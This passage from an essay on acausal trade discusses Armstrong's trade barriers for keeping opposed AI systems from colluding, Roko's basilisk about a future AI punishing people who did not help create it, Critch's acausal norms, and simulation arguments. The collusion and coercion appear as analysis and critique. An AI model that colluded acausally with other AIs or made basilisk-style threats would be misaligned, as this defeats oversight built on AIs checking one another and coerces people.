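A defender of acausal trade can reply that the theorem assumes what is in dispute, because it tests each program by changing it while holding the other fixed. If Bob has worked out from general principles how agents like Alice choose, Alice's decision to cheat may be evidence that he expected her to cheat. The reply is coherent, but it relies on evidential or logical dependence, as cooperation with a twin does. It also requires Bob's prediction to be accurate enough to vary with what Alice actually decides, whereas in the twin case Alice could expect a match without predicting anyone.

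### What can break the trade

Armstrong devised a way to stop such trade, hoping to keep AI systems that were meant to oppose each other from cooperating. *Acausal trade barriers* describes two agents with no causal contact, Clippy, which wants paperclips, and Stapley, which wants staples. They reason identically apart from their goals. Each can make either one item of the kind it wants or ten of the kind the other wants. Because they expect to choose alike, each makes what the other wants, and each gets ten of the items it wants instead of one.

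Armstrong then changes what Clippy wants. From the number of paperclips, Clippy now subtracts the number it would expect if a very unlikely accident had prevented anyone from switching it on. Stapley's goal changes in the same way. The new values are:

- **If both cooperate,** there are ten paperclips. Stapley would have made them even if Clippy had never run, so Clippy's score is about 10 − 10 = 0.
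- **If both defect,** there is one paperclip, which would not exist without Clippy, so Clippy's score is 1 − 0 = 1.

Both therefore defect. A commenter objected that anyone can end cooperation by rewriting the payoffs. Armstrong answered that his change removes an agent's gains from trade but keeps what it achieves directly, and that making the change doesn't require knowing what the trade would be. The example shows that acausal trade requires agents to care about distant outcomes for their own sake, because an agent that values only the difference it makes has nothing to gain from trade.

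In *"Fully" acausal trade*, Armstrong adds that the method works when the partner is in another universe but fails when it is in the next room, because agents in neighbouring rooms will interact after they choose. He uses "fully acausal" only for trade with no later interaction.

Defenders of acausal trade often use analogies to make it seem ordinary. Someone might learn that an ancient people promised to reward anyone who left an apple in a certain place, and that their descendants still keep the promise. She has never met them and will never see the reward, yet leaving the apple could be sensible. Critics object that causation is missing in only one direction, because the descendants will look for the apple and so leaving it there causes the reward. In trade between universes, they say, nobody checks, and the partner will help or not regardless of what the agent does. This is a sound objection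 to the analogy. Everyday cases show that people can trade without negotiating or without seeing the result, but not that an act can matter to a partner it doesn't causally affect.

Another objection is that there are too many possible partners to model. For any agent that would reward an act, one can imagine another that would punish it. Pascal's wager has the same weakness, because a god who rewards belief is only one of many conceivable gods. LessWrong's answer is that an agent can divide its help among many possible partners in proportion to their probability. In Armstrong's model with rising costs, trading with a partner who has a one-in-a-thousand chance of existing brings an expected gain of 0.0000005. A million such partners would together bring 0.5, if the agent could help each of them separately. But the agent would first have to identify what each of them wants, and the calculation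 assumes that they have also identified what the agent wants. Armstrong concluded that the main obstacles are practical, because agents may be too unusual to predict, have incompatible goals or ideas of fairness, or refuse to trade.

### Threats and Roko's basilisk

If an agent can respond to a promise from someone she will never meet, she might also respond to a threat. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, which a user called Roko posted on LessWrong in 2010. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* explains the argument with two agents. Alice knows the source code of Bob, who will exist later. Bob's code makes him do things Alice likes if she has left him money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. Knowing this, she seems to have a reason to pay him before he exists. Roko put a future superintelligent AI in Bob's place and suggested that it might punish people who had foreseen it but had not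 done everything they could to help create it. He intended this as an argument against building that kind of AI.

Most readers on the forum rejected the argument, and there are good reasons to ignore it. Once the AI exists, punishing people cannot change what they did earlier, so the AI would waste resources by doing so. Under CDT, this is enough to show that the AI would not punish anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, observed in 2014 that people who favour cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can't rely on this reason alone, since they think an agent should sometimes accept a loss that no longer causes any benefit.

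However, Yudkowsky saw other obstacles. The AI would do best if people believed its threat and it never carried the threat out. To be in Alice's position, a person would need to know the AI's code well enough to rule out a bluff, and Yudkowsky thought nobody on Earth had this knowledge, even if they were trying to get it. Threats also work only on those who give in. An agent can accept mutually beneficial exchanges and refuse all threats, so a good predictor would gain nothing by threatening it. An FDT agent refuses to pay the $1 blackmailer for the same reason.

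Such a policy needs a way to tell threats from offers. In Armstrong's model, the agents who join only if they gain can tell them apart because they compare every deal with having no dealings. An offer improves on that baseline, while a threat makes the agent worse off than if the other party had never existed.

*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* raises a possible exception. An AI would have a causal reason to carry out the punishment if it suspected it was in a simulation whose makers would punish leniency. But it could equally imagine makers who punish cruelty, and it has no evidence for either kind.

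Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post and banned the subject for several years. He later explained that he had never thought Roko was right, but had worried that some variant might work. The ban drew far more attention to the idea and led many outsiders to assume that the forum's users believed it.

### Norms instead of bargains

Critch has since argued that people interested in acausal trade focus too much on pairs of civilisations simulating each other. Proofs and arguments need less computation and avoid the regress. He also thinks a civilisation should ask what a great many civilisations would endorse and act on that, rather than look for individual partners. It would then need to predict only what reasonable agents in general would accept. He compares this to moral philosophy and calls the result "acausal normalcy".

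His logical model is a relative of Löb's theorem called Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement that everyone follows a certain norm, and suppose everyone will follow it if they can prove "if x is provable, then x is true". The lemma says that they will follow it:

1. A proof of x would also be a proof of "if x is provable, then x is true", because a true statement follows from anything.
2. Such a proof would lead everyone to follow the norm. So if x is provable, x is true.
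3. Step 2 has just proved the statement that everyone was looking for, so they all follow the norm.

The lemma explains how agents could settle on a norm without a regress, but not which norm they would choose. Critch's main candidate is respect for boundaries, for example by asking for consent before entering someone's home or visiting another civilisation's planet. He thinks such norms are easy to discover because boundaries exist everywhere, from cell membranes to national borders, but he doesn't expect AI systems to follow them automatically.

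Critics reply that human moral philosophy may reflect conditions on Earth, and that agents elsewhere may share norms no human has thought of. They also doubt that results about FairBots extend to realistic agents, because searching for proofs would take them far too long. Critch's proposal reduces the problem of countless partners, because an agent no longer has to guess each one's goals, but it still requires acausal dependence. A civilisation that follows a norm only to benefit from others following it must still believe that their conduct varies with its own.

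### Could a causal theorist take part?

An agent who follows CDT could take part if she could commit herself early enough. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) notes that such an agent would rewrite her own code before facing Newcomb's predictor. In the same way, she could turn herself into a FairBot before a partner read her code. But under CDT she has a reason to commit only if doing so influences the partner's prediction. If the partner is in another universe and predicts her by pure reasoning, nothing she does to her code will affect that prediction.

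If Clippy is unsure whether it is a simulation, it could have a causal reason to cooperate, similar to the one in Newcomb's problem. Suppose Stapley simulates Clippy and makes ten paperclips only if the simulated Clippy cooperates. Unlike the twins, the real and simulated Clippy want the same thing. Let s be Clippy's credence that it is the simulation. If it is, cooperating causes ten real paperclips to exist. If it isn't, cooperating results in one fewer. Under CDT, Clippy should therefore cooperate if 10s > 1 − s, or equivalently if s is above 1/11 (about 9%).

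The argument fails if Stapley predicts Clippy by proof or by general reasoning, because Stapley then runs no simulation that Clippy could be. A good predictor might well prefer those methods, since they need less computation. In *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, Tom Davidson argues that our world is the kind of world a trader would simulate, because it is about to develop the ability to make binding deals. He thinks that even someone who ran the simulation for entertainment would sell what they learned to traders. His argument might raise a person's credence that a trader is watching, but only if she already takes seriously the idea that she is in a simulation.

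Stapley also needs a reason to keep its side of the bargain. If it also follows CDT, then once it has seen the simulated Clippy cooperate, it gains nothing by making paperclips and ends up with one fewer staple. It will make them only if it suspects that it is a simulation and that Clippy is waiting to see what it does.
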